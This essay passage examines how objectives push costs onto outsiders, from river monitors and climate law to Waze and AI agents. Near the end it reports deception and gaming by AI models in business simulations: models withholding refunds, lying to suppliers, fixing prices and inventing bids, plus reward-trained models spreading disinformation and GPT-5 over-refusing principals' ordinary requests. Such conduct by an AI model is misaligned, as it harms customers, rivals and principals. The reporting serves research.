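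Spreading smoke thinly can reduce total harm if concentrations below some level do people little harm. But if harm is proportional to the dose, ten thousand people breathing a little can be as bad as a hundred breathing a lot. Sulphur dioxide also turns into fine particles and acid rain as it travels, so more time in the air can make it more harmful. A plant got the same credit under the ground-level limits in all of these cases.

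### The line at a water monitor

A monitoring station can create a border inside a single city. Chinese officials measure river pollution at fixed stations, and each station detects only what entered the water upstream. Waste from a factory just upstream affects the reading, but the same waste discharged a few hundred metres away, just downstream, might not.

Polluting firms immediately upstream of Chinese monitors emitted over 57% less of a standard water pollutant than firms immediately downstream. They were also over 24% less productive, which gives an idea of the economic burden of stricter enforcement. Firms in clean industries showed no productivity gap. The gap appeared only after the central government tied officials' promotions to the monitors' readings, and it came mainly from cities whose leaders could still be promoted.

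This is weaker evidence of cost export than the pollution at provincial borders. Officials may have made firms upstream of the monitor cut their pollution and left downstream firms alone, which would have helped everyone along the river to some degree. Costs are exported if production moves downstream of the monitor, or if officials go easier on downstream firms to offset the burden on upstream ones. Either way, people downstream can be full residents of the city, with votes, and still miss out on protection because of where the monitor is. An objective can thus cover fewer people than its designers intended.

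### Making officials answer for the border

China's next five-year plan, from 2006, changed the promotion rules to make officials more accountable for water quality where rivers cross provincial borders. Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao compared monitoring stations at provincial borders with stations in the interior, before and after the change. The pollutant that the government had targeted fell more at the borders. Heavy metals, which it had not targeted, did not fall, so a river could meet its target for organic waste while carrying as much lead as before.

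Cai and colleagues recount that provinces missed the target again in 2006, and that at the end of 2007 the central government ordered the immediate removal of local officials whose areas fell short. China met the overall targets by the end of 2010. Few governments could dismiss officials on that scale, and none can dismiss officials in a neighbouring country.

Payment is a gentler way to get an upstream government to limit pollution. VoxChina describes the Xin'an River, which runs from Anhui, a relatively poor province, into a lake in wealthy Zhejiang. Under an agreement that began in 2012, Zhejiang would pay Anhui 100 million yuan a year if the water at the border met an agreed standard, and Anhui would pay Zhejiang the same amount if it did not. The central government contributed more. This resembles the bargain that the city with the incinerator could have offered its village, except that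 here the people downstream pay to avoid a harm. That may be hard to defend as fair, but it gives Anhui a direct financial interest in clean water beyond its border.

Brazil now has river basin committees, in which upstream and downstream counties bargain over water with state officials and local groups. Lipscomb and Mobarak found that pollution rose by about 2.1% per kilometre towards the exit border where no committee operated, and by 0.3% where one did. They call the result suggestive, and it rests on only 339 readings from 23 stations, too few to rule out chance. In their model, pollution no longer jumps obviously at the border if a mayor gives people downstream half the weight she gives her own residents. So a committee may be able to remove most of the pattern without making her impartial, although residents downstream would still bear more pollution than they would under equal weights.

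### The good-neighbour provision

The US Clean Air Act's good-neighbour provision requires each state's plan for meeting national air limits to prevent emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet them. If a plan doesn't do this, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can impose one that does.

The hard part is deciding which states must cut emissions, and by how much, since a dozen states may contribute to the smog over one city. The EPA usually starts by using an atmospheric model to find which states add at least 1% of the permitted concentration at a downwind monitor where pollution exceeds the limit or may exceed it. It then requires those states to make the cuts available below a certain cost per ton, so states that have already cleaned up have less left to do. The Supreme Court approved this use of cost in 2014. Power plant emissions in the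 eastern states fell a great deal under such rules, though cheap natural gas was replacing coal at the same time.

The latest version, a 2023 EPA plan to cut smog-forming emissions from power plants and factories in 23 states, has fared worse. Lower courts soon paused the EPA's decisions on about half of those states, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court put the plan on hold by five votes to four. The majority thought the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same cuts still made sense if so many states dropped out. In March 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the plan. A legal duty to protect outsiders thus depended on whether later officials wanted to enforce it, and people downwind could not vote in the states that objected.

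### The no-harm rule between countries

No agency can impose a plan on a country that pollutes its neighbour, but under the *no-harm rule* a state must not let activities on its territory cause significant damage to another state's.

The best-known ruling on cross-border pollution concerns a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the American border. In the 1920s the owners built two 409-foot chimneys and increased production, and sulphur fumes travelled down the valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to an arbitration tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to control its emissions according to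 the weather. The outsiders got both money and protection, but only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

Later cases made the rule broader and less absolute. When Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river between them, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had failed to notify and consult Argentina properly, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The mill kept running. The rule requires *due diligence*, meaning a state must take all reasonable steps to prevent significant harm, including assessing the risk beforehand. A state that does so has not broken the rule even if harm occurs.

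In July 2025 the ICJ applied the rule to climate change, in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. It concluded that states' duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers greenhouse gas emissions, that the standard of diligence is stringent, and that a state in breach may owe reparation to those it has injured. The opinion is not binding, and a country seeking compensation would still have to connect its losses to another country's wrongful conduct. That is far harder when nearly every country has contributed to the warming than it was at Trail, where one smelter had polluted one valley.

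The no-harm rule also applies only between countries. The villagers downwind of the incinerator could rely on it only if a national border lay between them and the city, and even then their own government would have to take up the case.

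## Can an objective with a time limit push costs into the future?

An objective can push costs onto people who will feel them only after its *horizon*, the last moment at which it counts consequences. Unlike people downwind of a running smelter, they can't complain while the damage is being done. Chess programmers ran into this horizon problem more than fifty years ago.

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, mostly by adding up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 point and a bishop worth 3. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) showed that stopping the search at a fixed depth causes errors, which he named the *horizon effect*.

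ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells a classic example. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and the program playing White searches only three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). If the bishop retreats, a black pawn advances, and the program counts the bishop as lost and scores the line at −3. But White can first push a pawn to threaten a knight. Black takes the pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search ends with the bishop still on the board. The program scores this line at −1 and plays it. Black then traps the bishop anyway, leaving White 4 points down instead of 3.

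The program gave up a point to move a loss to a time its score didn't cover. The city's AI did much the same with its incinerator, except that in the program's case the cost sink is the player's own future. Programs of the period sometimes made sacrifices like this five or six moves in a row, and went from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The score also omits gains beyond the horizon, so a program may take an advantage early even if it would have been worth more later. A city AI scored only up to the next election could sell a young woodland for pulp instead of letting it grow into timber.

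The usual remedy in chess is *quiescence search*. If a program reaches its normal depth in an unsettled position, such as one where a queen is under attack, it keeps searching until the position is quiet, and only then adds up the pieces. To save time, it usually considers only captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves. In the bishop example, the danger is a pawn move that captures nothing, so a search limited to captures treats the position as quiet and stops too soon.

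Looking at every move would catch this threat but miss slower ones, and it takes a lot of computation. With about 30 legal moves a side, looking one more move ahead for each player multiplies the number of positions by about 900 if the program takes no shortcuts. In 1992 the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an "unresolved defect" of chess programs, as quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. Modern programs still have to stop searching at some point, but they look so far ahead that the effect seldom matters against a human.

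### Moving and fixed horizons

The chess program's horizon moves forward with every turn, so the loss it postponed soon comes back into view. An AI that manages a city can have a moving horizon too. Suppose it counts costs over the next four years and makes a new plan every January. A bridge will have to close in the fourth year, at a cost of 100, unless the AI repairs it for 10. It can also patch the bridge for 3, which delays the closure by a year. Patching moves the closure into the fifth year, which doesn't count, so the AI patches. The following January it faces the same choice and patches again. After ten years it has spent 30 on patches, and the bridge still needs the repair. (An agent that pays a penalty only when it finishes a task may put off finishing for a similar reason.)

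A longer horizon would fix this. If the AI counted costs over seven years, it would need four patches, at a total cost of 12, to delay the closure past the horizon, and the repair would be cheaper.

If the council scores the AI only up to an election in four years, the horizon stays fixed at the election. The AI patches the bridge once, and the later closure never counts against its score. Looking further ahead helps a chess program because its makers want it to win the whole game, and the score at the horizon is only a poor guide to that. But even a perfect forecast of traffic after the election wouldn't change this AI's decision, because nothing in the forecast affects its score.

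### The water left in the reservoir

Reservoir engineers often work with fixed horizons. A reservoir might hold 100 units of water, each worth £1 of electricity this year or £3 next year, when the operator expects a drought. A controller that counts only this year's revenue would release all the water by 31 December.

One fix is to require the reservoir to end the year as full as it began. *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) does this because its planning model would otherwise use up the water at the end of the period to save on fuel at thermal power stations. The rule is simple, but it stops the operator from saving extra water before a drought or using more before a wet spring.

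Alternatively, engineers can give the controller a credit, called a *terminal value*, for whatever is left at the horizon. If each unit of water left on 31 December earns a credit of £2, the controller keeps any unit that would bring in less than £2 now. Antares' *water values* describes a power-system simulator that prices leftover water this way at the end of every week.

Someone then has to work out what the water is worth. *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019) explains that the ideal terminal value is the true value of continuing forever from that point. But engineers often use a short horizon because they can't solve the problem with no time limit. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) gets around some of this by building the terminal value from an existing control policy, though someone must first have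 found a reasonable one.

Setting the terminal value of stored water too high or too low can cause serious problems. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning*, blame an overestimate for the high water at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona in the early 1980s, when a large inflow forced operators to spill water and badly eroded the spillways. They blame an underestimate for low storage at California's Shasta Dam in 2021. Their calculations for two reservoirs in Oregon show that the terminal value also depends on how far past the planning period they look. In February, an extra million cubic metres in the upper reservoir was worth 392 megawatt-hours if they looked four weeks past the planning period, but 490 if they looked twelve weeks past it, because the longer period reached into the dry season.

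The value placed on water left at the end of a plan can also be so high that nobody benefits from the water. In *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023), water missing from the dam at the end costs the operator more than using it could earn, so the best plan always ends with the dam full.

Terminal values can work well when engineers estimate them carefully. *Estimating the Economic Value of Interannual Reservoir Storage in Water Resource Systems* (Khadem, Rougé and colleagues, 2018) modelled 30 reservoirs in California's Central Valley over 72 years, one year at a time. A search algorithm found the end-of-year values for stored water that gave the best results over the whole period. At Shasta, an extra million cubic metres was worth about $52,000 when the reservoir was nearly empty and $7,500 when it was full. Average yearly water shortages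 were 80% smaller and cost 98% less than in a simulation of historical operation. Some of that improvement came from giving the model each year's inflows in advance, which real operators don't have.

Khadem and colleagues also tested the values on 100 reshuffled versions of the historical record, most with a worse drought than the real one. Total shortages were always smaller than in the historical simulation, but in 37 cases the worst three-year shortage was larger.

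Their objective counts benefits to cities, farms and hydropower plants, so the value of leftover water reflects those uses. A terminal value makes the objective cover more time, but not more people. If the objective leaves out losses to fishermen downstream this year, the value of next year's water will exclude their losses too.

Engineers can sometimes check whether they need a terminal value. *How long is long enough?* (2024) gives a test for energy storage such as batteries. The planner solves the planning problem twice, once requiring the store to end as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both solutions leave the store at the same level after, say, the first few hours, the planner can safely act on those hours, because the level required at the end of the plan doesn't affect them. This test suits a battery that fills and empties every day, but it is unlikely to work for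 carbon dioxide or nuclear waste, whose effects last far longer than any plan.

### Discounting as a gradual horizon

A horizon gives a harm full weight one day and none the next. *Discounting* reduces the weight a little every year instead. At a yearly rate r, a harm of size D that happens in t years counts today as

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

At 5% a year, a harm of 1,000 in 50 years counts as about 87. The result depends heavily on the rate:

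| Yearly rate | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 905 | 608 | 370 | 137 |
| 3% | 744 | 228 | 52 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 614 | 87 | 7.6 | 0.06 |

An AI that discounts future harm at 5% a year will postpone any harm that grows more slowly than that. It would choose to cause 1,000 units of harm in 50 years over 100 units now, even though the later harm is ten times as large. A harm of 1 unit a year that never ends counts as 20 units in total, about 18 of which come from the first 50 years.

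Many reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, discount future rewards. Suppose the designers multiply rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. If each step is a day, a harm three years from now has almost no influence on what the agent learns.

### Money, welfare and dates of birth

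The best argument for discounting money is that money can grow. If an investment earns 5% a year, £87 today becomes about £1,000 in 50 years. If the city could spend £200 now to prevent £1,000 of damage in 50 years, it would do better to invest the £200, which would grow to about £2,300, and pay for the damage out of that. But this helps future people only if the city invests the money, the fund reaches those who suffer the damage, and money can make up for it.

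Future people may also be richer, in which case losing £1,000 would hurt them less. Economists often combine this with a preference for earlier benefits in one formula:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and δ is the *pure rate of time preference*, a discount that applies only because something happens later. If δ is 1%, η is 2 and g is 2%, the discount rate is 5%. Setting δ to zero lowers the rate to 4%, and the harm of 1,000 in 50 years then counts as 141 instead of 87. Most of the discount therefore comes from growth, and that part would disappear if the people harmed were no richer than people today.

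The city's harmony score adds up welfare rather than money. If future residents are richer and so feel a loss less, their welfare figures should already reflect that. Applying the full 5% discount rate to welfare would count their wealth twice, so only δ, the discount for time alone, could still be justified.

The case against δ is that being born later seems no better a reason to ignore someone's suffering than living outside the city limits. Asthma will feel the same to a child 50 years from now as it does to a child today. Yet an AI that discounted welfare at 5% a year would give eleven children asthma in 50 years to spare one child now.

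Defenders of δ can reply that future people might not exist, since a catastrophe could kill everyone first. This is a good reason to give later harms slightly less weight, but the discount rate should then match the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, which would have to be very high to justify 5%.

A more troubling reply is that equal weights could demand too much of people alive today. If a small sacrifice now would help every later generation, and there may be thousands, equal weights could require us to keep making sacrifices until we had little left. Some philosophers conclude that we may care more about ourselves and our children than about distant descendants. But that supports limits on what morality can require of us more clearly than it supports a constant discount rate, which would eventually make a whole population count for less than one person today. Whether an objective can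 include all future people at all is a separate difficulty.

### German climate law after 2030

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required emissions to fall by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits until then for each sector of the economy. It set no limits for later years and only instructed the government to set some in 2025. A group of people, some very young and some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, complained to the country's highest court.

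The court partly agreed with them in March 2021. It found that the Act irreversibly offloaded major burdens onto the years after 2030, meaning the burdens of cutting emissions rather than the damage from climate change (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021). The court read the German constitution as requiring the country to become climate-neutral eventually and to help keep warming well below 2°C. Meeting those goals limits the total carbon dioxide that can be emitted, so every tonne emitted before 2030 leaves less for afterwards.

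Suppose a country emits 4 units a year in 2030 and has a remaining carbon budget of 40 units. It can cut its emissions to zero in a straight line over 20 years. If only 10 units are left, it has 5 years. Almost everything people do still involves some emissions, so the court thought that cutting them that fast could threaten practically every kind of freedom. One generation may not use up large parts of the carbon budget while bearing little of the burden itself if this leaves the next generation with a drastic one.

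The court did not find the 2030 target itself unconstitutional. German experts had estimated that the Act would use up most of the country's remaining carbon budget by 2030, but the court considered the estimate too uncertain to decide the question. It also found no breach of the state's duty to protect people from climate change, and left open whether Germany owed that duty to the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out in more detail how emissions would fall after 2030.

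Parliament amended the Act within months. It raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it loosened the yearly limits on individual sectors, so that one sector's extra cuts could make up for another's shortfall, but it kept the national targets.

The young complainants could bring the case because they were already alive and would still be alive after 2030. The Act covered them as Germans, but it stopped at 2030, before much of their adult lives. The court said the state also has a duty towards future generations, but someone born in 2080 could not have brought the complaint.

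### Passing the problem on

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks the lack of contact between distant generations makes climate change especially hard to solve. Burning fuel mostly benefits the people who burn it, while much of the warming comes later. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), he describes a simplified version of the problem, which he calls the *Pure Intergenerational Problem*, where one generation is gone before the next arrives.

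Suppose each generation gains 10 by polluting and does 30 in harm to the next. If no generation pollutes, each ends with 0. If they all pollute, the first ends with 10 and every later one with −20, so every generation except the first would prefer that none did. But each generation chooses after its predecessors have chosen, and polluting gains it 10 whatever they did.

Each generation's choice about whether to pollute resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects. Countries in that position can often escape it by agreeing on penalties or by threatening to end a trade deal if another country pollutes. Future people can't threaten us or refuse to trade with us, because they don't exist yet. The first generation also gains nothing from an agreement not to pollute, since nobody before it could have spared it any harm. If the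 first generation pollutes, the second bears the harm whatever it does, so it has no selfish reason to hold back either.

In principle, future people could pay us to stop polluting. The first generation could give up polluting and save 15 less for its successors. It would then gain 15 instead of 10, and the next generation would lose 15 instead of 30. Both would be better off, but the victims would be paying, as when Zhejiang agreed to pay Anhui for clean water. This also relies on the first generation's goodwill, because nothing stops it from saving less and still polluting.

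Gardiner adds that delay makes the problem larger. Each generation that fails to act also builds more power stations and roads that depend on fossil fuels, which makes later cuts more expensive. Delay could even put some later generation in so much danger that it would be justified in burning more fuel to protect itself, though this would harm the people who come after it. He also suspects that the complexity of climate change makes it easy for people alive today to deceive themselves. Politicians can dwell on scientific uncertainty, or on simple calculations with high discount rates, and pay less attention to what they are passing on to later generations.

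Real generations overlap, which gives the young some influence. They can vote, go to court as the German complainants did, or refuse to pay for their elders' pensions. Gardiner doesn't think this solves the basic problem. Overlap gives little protection against harms that arrive after everyone now alive has died.

The most obvious reply is that future people inherit much more than our pollution. We leave them roads, vaccines, savings and scientific knowledge, and they can't pay us for any of it. If each generation in the example also left the next an inheritance worth 50, every later generation would end with 30 instead of −20. People who would have been poor without our factories have less reason to complain about inheriting some of the pollution.

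This reply weakens the claim that future people will be worse off than we are, but it doesn't show that the pollution was acceptable. Leaving the inheritance without the harm would have been better for later generations and would have cost the earlier one only 10. The reply is stronger where the pollution helped produce the inheritance, as when burning coal paid for some of the railways and laboratories. But the people who inherit the wealth may not be those who suffer the harm. A patent inherited by someone in another country doesn't compensate a farmer who has lost land to the sea.

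The reply is also less reassuring for an AI with a fixed deadline. People invest for their descendants partly because they care about them. An AI whose score stops at the next election has no reason to plant a wood, train apprentices or repair the bridge unless the benefits arrive before the vote, because its score leaves out later benefits as well as later costs. A council could add a value for the woods, bridges and skills that remain at the deadline, but the people who will depend on them would have no say in setting that value.

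## Do AI systems in use or under test already do this?

Some do, mostly on a small scale. Navigation apps save their users time by sending them down other people's streets, and language models running simulated shops have kept money they owed customers. Other systems harm people nobody told them to consider, but they aren't exporting a cost, because the harm would not otherwise have fallen on the people they serve.

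### Shortcuts through Leonia

Leonia, New Jersey, is near one of the bridges into New York City. The navigation app Waze looks for the fastest route for each user, so it sends drivers through the town when the highway is slow. As the app became popular, Leonia's streets filled up at rush hour. The town briefly closed the streets to drivers from elsewhere, but this turned out to be illegal.

Waze's objective is its users' travel time, which leaves out the residents of the streets it sends drivers through. Suppose 600 drivers each save 3 minutes by leaving the highway, while 400 residents each lose 6. The drivers save 1,800 minutes and the residents lose 2,400, but the app would choose the same route even if the residents lost 24,000. This is cost export, because the route shifts delay from the drivers to the residents. A resident may use Waze too, but the app counts her minutes only while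 she follows its directions, so it ignores the time she spends waiting to back out of her drive.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, treat an externality as a gap between the benefit that a company could have produced and the benefit that it did produce. They imagine a company that sincerely wants to benefit people as well as itself. It compares possible settings for its system, θ, by its own gain, U, and by its estimate of the benefit to people, B̂. It discards any setting if another would be better on one count and no worse on the other. From the rest it picks the one with the highest B̂, called θ*. If it had known the real benefit, B, it might have picked a different setting, θ°. The externality is the difference:

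ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

In the example, a company that knows only about drivers estimates the benefit of the shortcut at 1,800 minutes, when the real figure is −600. Keeping the traffic on the highway would have a benefit of 0. If the shortcut also suits the company, the company picks it, and ΔB is −600.

Treating users fairly does not protect people outside the system. Waze could give every driver an equally good route and still fill the town of Leonia with cars. Kulynych and colleagues make the same point about Airbnb, which could ensure that hosts accept guests of every background equally often while short-term rentals still disrupt housing for poorer people nearby.

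They also show that, for one class of utility functions, the loss from a small error in B̂ grows roughly with the square of the error. Leaving out a whole town is a large error, so this result gives little idea of how much Leonia lost.

ΔB can also be zero even when residents have good reason to complain. If together they lost only 1,000 minutes, a fully informed company would still send the traffic through the town, because the total benefit would be 800. But the residents would have had no part in the decision, which is the usual test of an externality.

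Kulynych and colleagues used street maps and congestion reports, not traffic counts, so their study can't show whether drivers gained more than residents lost. They also cite research suggesting that heavy use of routing apps can worsen congestion for all drivers. To the extent that it does, the apps are failing their own users as well as exporting those users' delays.

### How residents fight back

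According to *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), Waze has no explicit way for non-users affected by its routes to give input. Some residents influence it anyway by reporting road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets. Waze chooses routes based on its users' travel time, so it is less likely to send them down a street that appears blocked.

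A town can do something similar with speed bumps, traffic lights or lower speed limits. Kulynych and colleagues worked out on which streets it should slow traffic. They represented the town as a network of junctions joined by road segments, and assumed Waze sends drivers through the town whenever some path through it is faster than the highway. They then used a program to search for the shortest total length of road on which the town would have to slow traffic so that no such path remained.

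In one traffic model, crossing Leonia takes 4 minutes, so Waze starts sending drivers there once highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour. If the town can make any street take up to 25% longer, it can keep those drivers out until the highway slows to 26 miles an hour. If it can make streets take 75% longer, it can keep them out until the highway slows to 19 miles an hour. For Lieusaint, a larger town in France, a 75% increase lowers the highway speed at which Waze starts sending drivers through town from 16 miles an hour to just under 10.

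This also slows the residents' own journeys, more in Lieusaint than in Leonia. Kulynych and colleagues expect that Waze would probably send the drivers through other places, so Leonia would protect itself by exporting the traffic again. Once traffic on the highway stops altogether, the route through the town is faster whatever the town does to its streets.

Kulynych and colleagues simulated a related defence against a bank. A bank that scores loan applicants to protect its profits will turn away some poor people who would have repaid. Its caution prevents some bad loans, but the people it wrongly refuses bear part of the cost. In the simulation, which was based on 1,000 German loan records, a group of volunteers took out and repaid carefully chosen loans, and the bank's software learned from the results. Ten such loans reduced wrongful refusals among poorer applicants by nine. But the bank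 also approved more loans that borrowers could not repay, so some of the cost moved back to the bank.

### Moving computing to another town

Large computing companies can choose where to run work that isn't urgent. In 2021 Google announced that it had begun moving some of this work, such as processing uploaded videos, to data centres where it expected more carbon-free electricity to be available at the time. Another company might send the work wherever electricity is cheapest. Neither objective accounts for effects on people who share air and water with the data centre that receives the work.

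Suppose a computing job needs 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. In a rainy region with coal power, it would emit 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide and evaporate 50 cubic metres of cooling water. In a sunny desert with solar power, it would emit 10 tonnes but evaporate 200 cubic metres. A scheduler that minimises only carbon sends the job to the desert, even if the wells there are nearly dry.

In 2023, Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues simulated data centres in different regions answering requests to a language model. They found that existing methods of distributing the work could make the environmental burden more unequal between regions. A method that minimised the burden on the worst-affected region reduced the inequality. They calculated these burdens rather than observing them, and the yearly water totals that companies publish are too coarse to show how a few extra hours of computing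 affect a particular town.

Moving work in this way is mostly neglect, because the scheduler shifts harm from one group of outsiders to another. Before the move, the smoke and water use harmed the first data centre's neighbours, and the scheduler's objective didn't include that harm either. The scheduler would be exporting a cost if, for example, a city ran it and counted only the city's own water.

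### A shop told to make money

Simulated businesses run by language models offer a more direct test, because the instructions state the objective. In early 2025, some models were too confused to exploit anyone. *Vending-Bench* (2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, tested whether a model could run a simulated vending machine business for a long time without losing track. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. It then sent an emergency email about the fees it still had to pay.

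The second version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. AIport reports that the instructions tell the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. Customers and suppliers therefore affect the score only through the money they bring in or cost.

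Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, withheld refunds from customers who complained about product quality. In its review of the year, it listed this among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. This is cost export on a very small scale. If a customer pays $3 for a stale packet of crisps, withholding the refund leaves the loss with the customer instead of the business.

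Opus 4.6 also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and got a 40% price cut. In a version of the test where several models ran machines at the same location, it organised a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that it also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. These actions hurt outsiders, but the model was taking money from them rather than passing on a loss of its own.

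A benchmark can make one of these harms count towards the score by charging the model for it. *AutoVend* (2026) gives a model 20 vending machines for 180 days and tells it to maximise net assets. Its instructions list fines for selling expired goods, along with rent and labour, among the things that reduce the total. If an expired sandwich would sell for 4, selling it would lose 2 with a fine of 6 but make 3 with a fine of 1. Neither figure changes if the buyer gets food poisoning.

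The objective doesn't fully determine what a model does, because later models behaved differently under the same instructions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and reports no sign of the deception those models had shown. Opus 4.8 also made less money than they did.

Training seems to explain part of the change. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents, and that Anthropic found this contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

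The next model tested behaved worse but was no more successful. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In five competitive runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 still finished behind both. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

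TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record mean balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

No real customer lost money in these simulations, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. A model that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones better. But Fable 5 also described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an action rather than on how much harm it does, but cautions against reading too much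 into one evaluation.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent under test also harmed a real outside company, Hugging Face (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). Even in everyday use, an outsider may not know whom to complain to. *Who Owns This Agent?*, the paper that recounts the Hugging Face case, gives the example of a badly configured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service. That company can see the traffic, but not whose agent is sending it or which vendor supplies the model. The vendor has records linking the agent's activity to an account, but doesn't know which of its many customers' sessions to search. An operator that never hears a complaint has one less reason to change what the agent does, even if it would be horrified by the damage if it knew about it.

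### Winning customers and votes

In the vending tests, a model gets its objective from its instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences, and measured what else changed as the models got better at winning approval.

| Task | Rise in success | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
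| Running for election | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Posting on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models did this even when they were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages show only relative changes, so the near tripling of disinformation in the social media task could mean a rise from 2 posts in 100 to 6 or from 20 to 58.

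This objective scores only whether people buy, not how they fare afterwards. If a truthful advertisement and a misleading one sell equally well, they score the same, and if the misleading one sells slightly better, training favours it.

This is evidence that rewarding success can make models harm people whose welfare the reward doesn't count. It isn't evidence of cost export, because a false claim about a rival candidate misleads voters without sparing the model's own candidate any harm. A closer test would give the seller a faulty product and let it choose between repairing the fault and hiding it.

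### What a loyalty score records

Companies are using language models to negotiate on people's behalf, and researchers have begun to measure whether the models stay loyal to the *principal*, the person they act for. Li and Shi built PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations in which an agent represents its principal while someone with different interests tries to extract information or concessions. In one example, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and fails if it tells the buyer that the owner would accept $12,000.

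The benchmark's main result is a "harm" rate, which measures harm to the principal. Nine of the 13 models had average rates below 20%, while GPT-5 reached 71%. Models in GPT-5's group failed mainly by refusing reasonable requests from their own principals, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Li and Shi included these requests so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

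One of PrincipalBench's six categories tests whether an agent protects outsiders' confidences. An agent acting for a witness, for example, fails if it names others who saw the incident. But the score does not record whether the buyer got a fair price or a safe car.

In an ordinary negotiation, it may not matter much that an agent gets the seller a higher price at the buyer's expense. If the seller would accept $12,000 and the buyer would pay up to $14,000, any price in that range leaves the two of them $2,000 better off in total, and a loyal agent only gets the seller a larger share of that gain. Most people accept this, much as they accept that one company may win customers from another.

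Suppose the car's brakes are worn, a repair would cost $800, and the seller has told the agent not to mention it. The seller avoids paying for the repair or accepting a lower price, and the buyer takes on the cost and the risk of a crash. If the brakes were on the benchmark's list of withheld facts, the benchmark would count mentioning them as a leak. Its measure of loyalty would treat this dangerous cost export the same way as ordinary discretion in a negotiation.

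Researchers are also training agents on this kind of measure. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, reward a negotiating agent according to

R = U − 0.5L

where U, between 0 and 1, is how well the agent advances the principal's task, and L, also between 0 and 1, is how much exploitable information the other side can work out from its reply. More sensitive facts count for more. If the brakes were the only such fact, an agent that completed the sale and hid them would earn 1, and an agent that completed it and disclosed them would earn 0.5. The buyer's loss appears nowhere in the formula.

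The training cut leakage in single replies by 31 to 44 percentage points, and agents got somewhat better at their tasks. Huang and colleagues assume that the principal is legitimate, and they set limits on loyalty, including that an agent must be truthful and put legal and safety duties first. Those limits should rule out hiding worn brakes. But the reward doesn't measure whether an agent respects them, so a high score is no evidence that it does.

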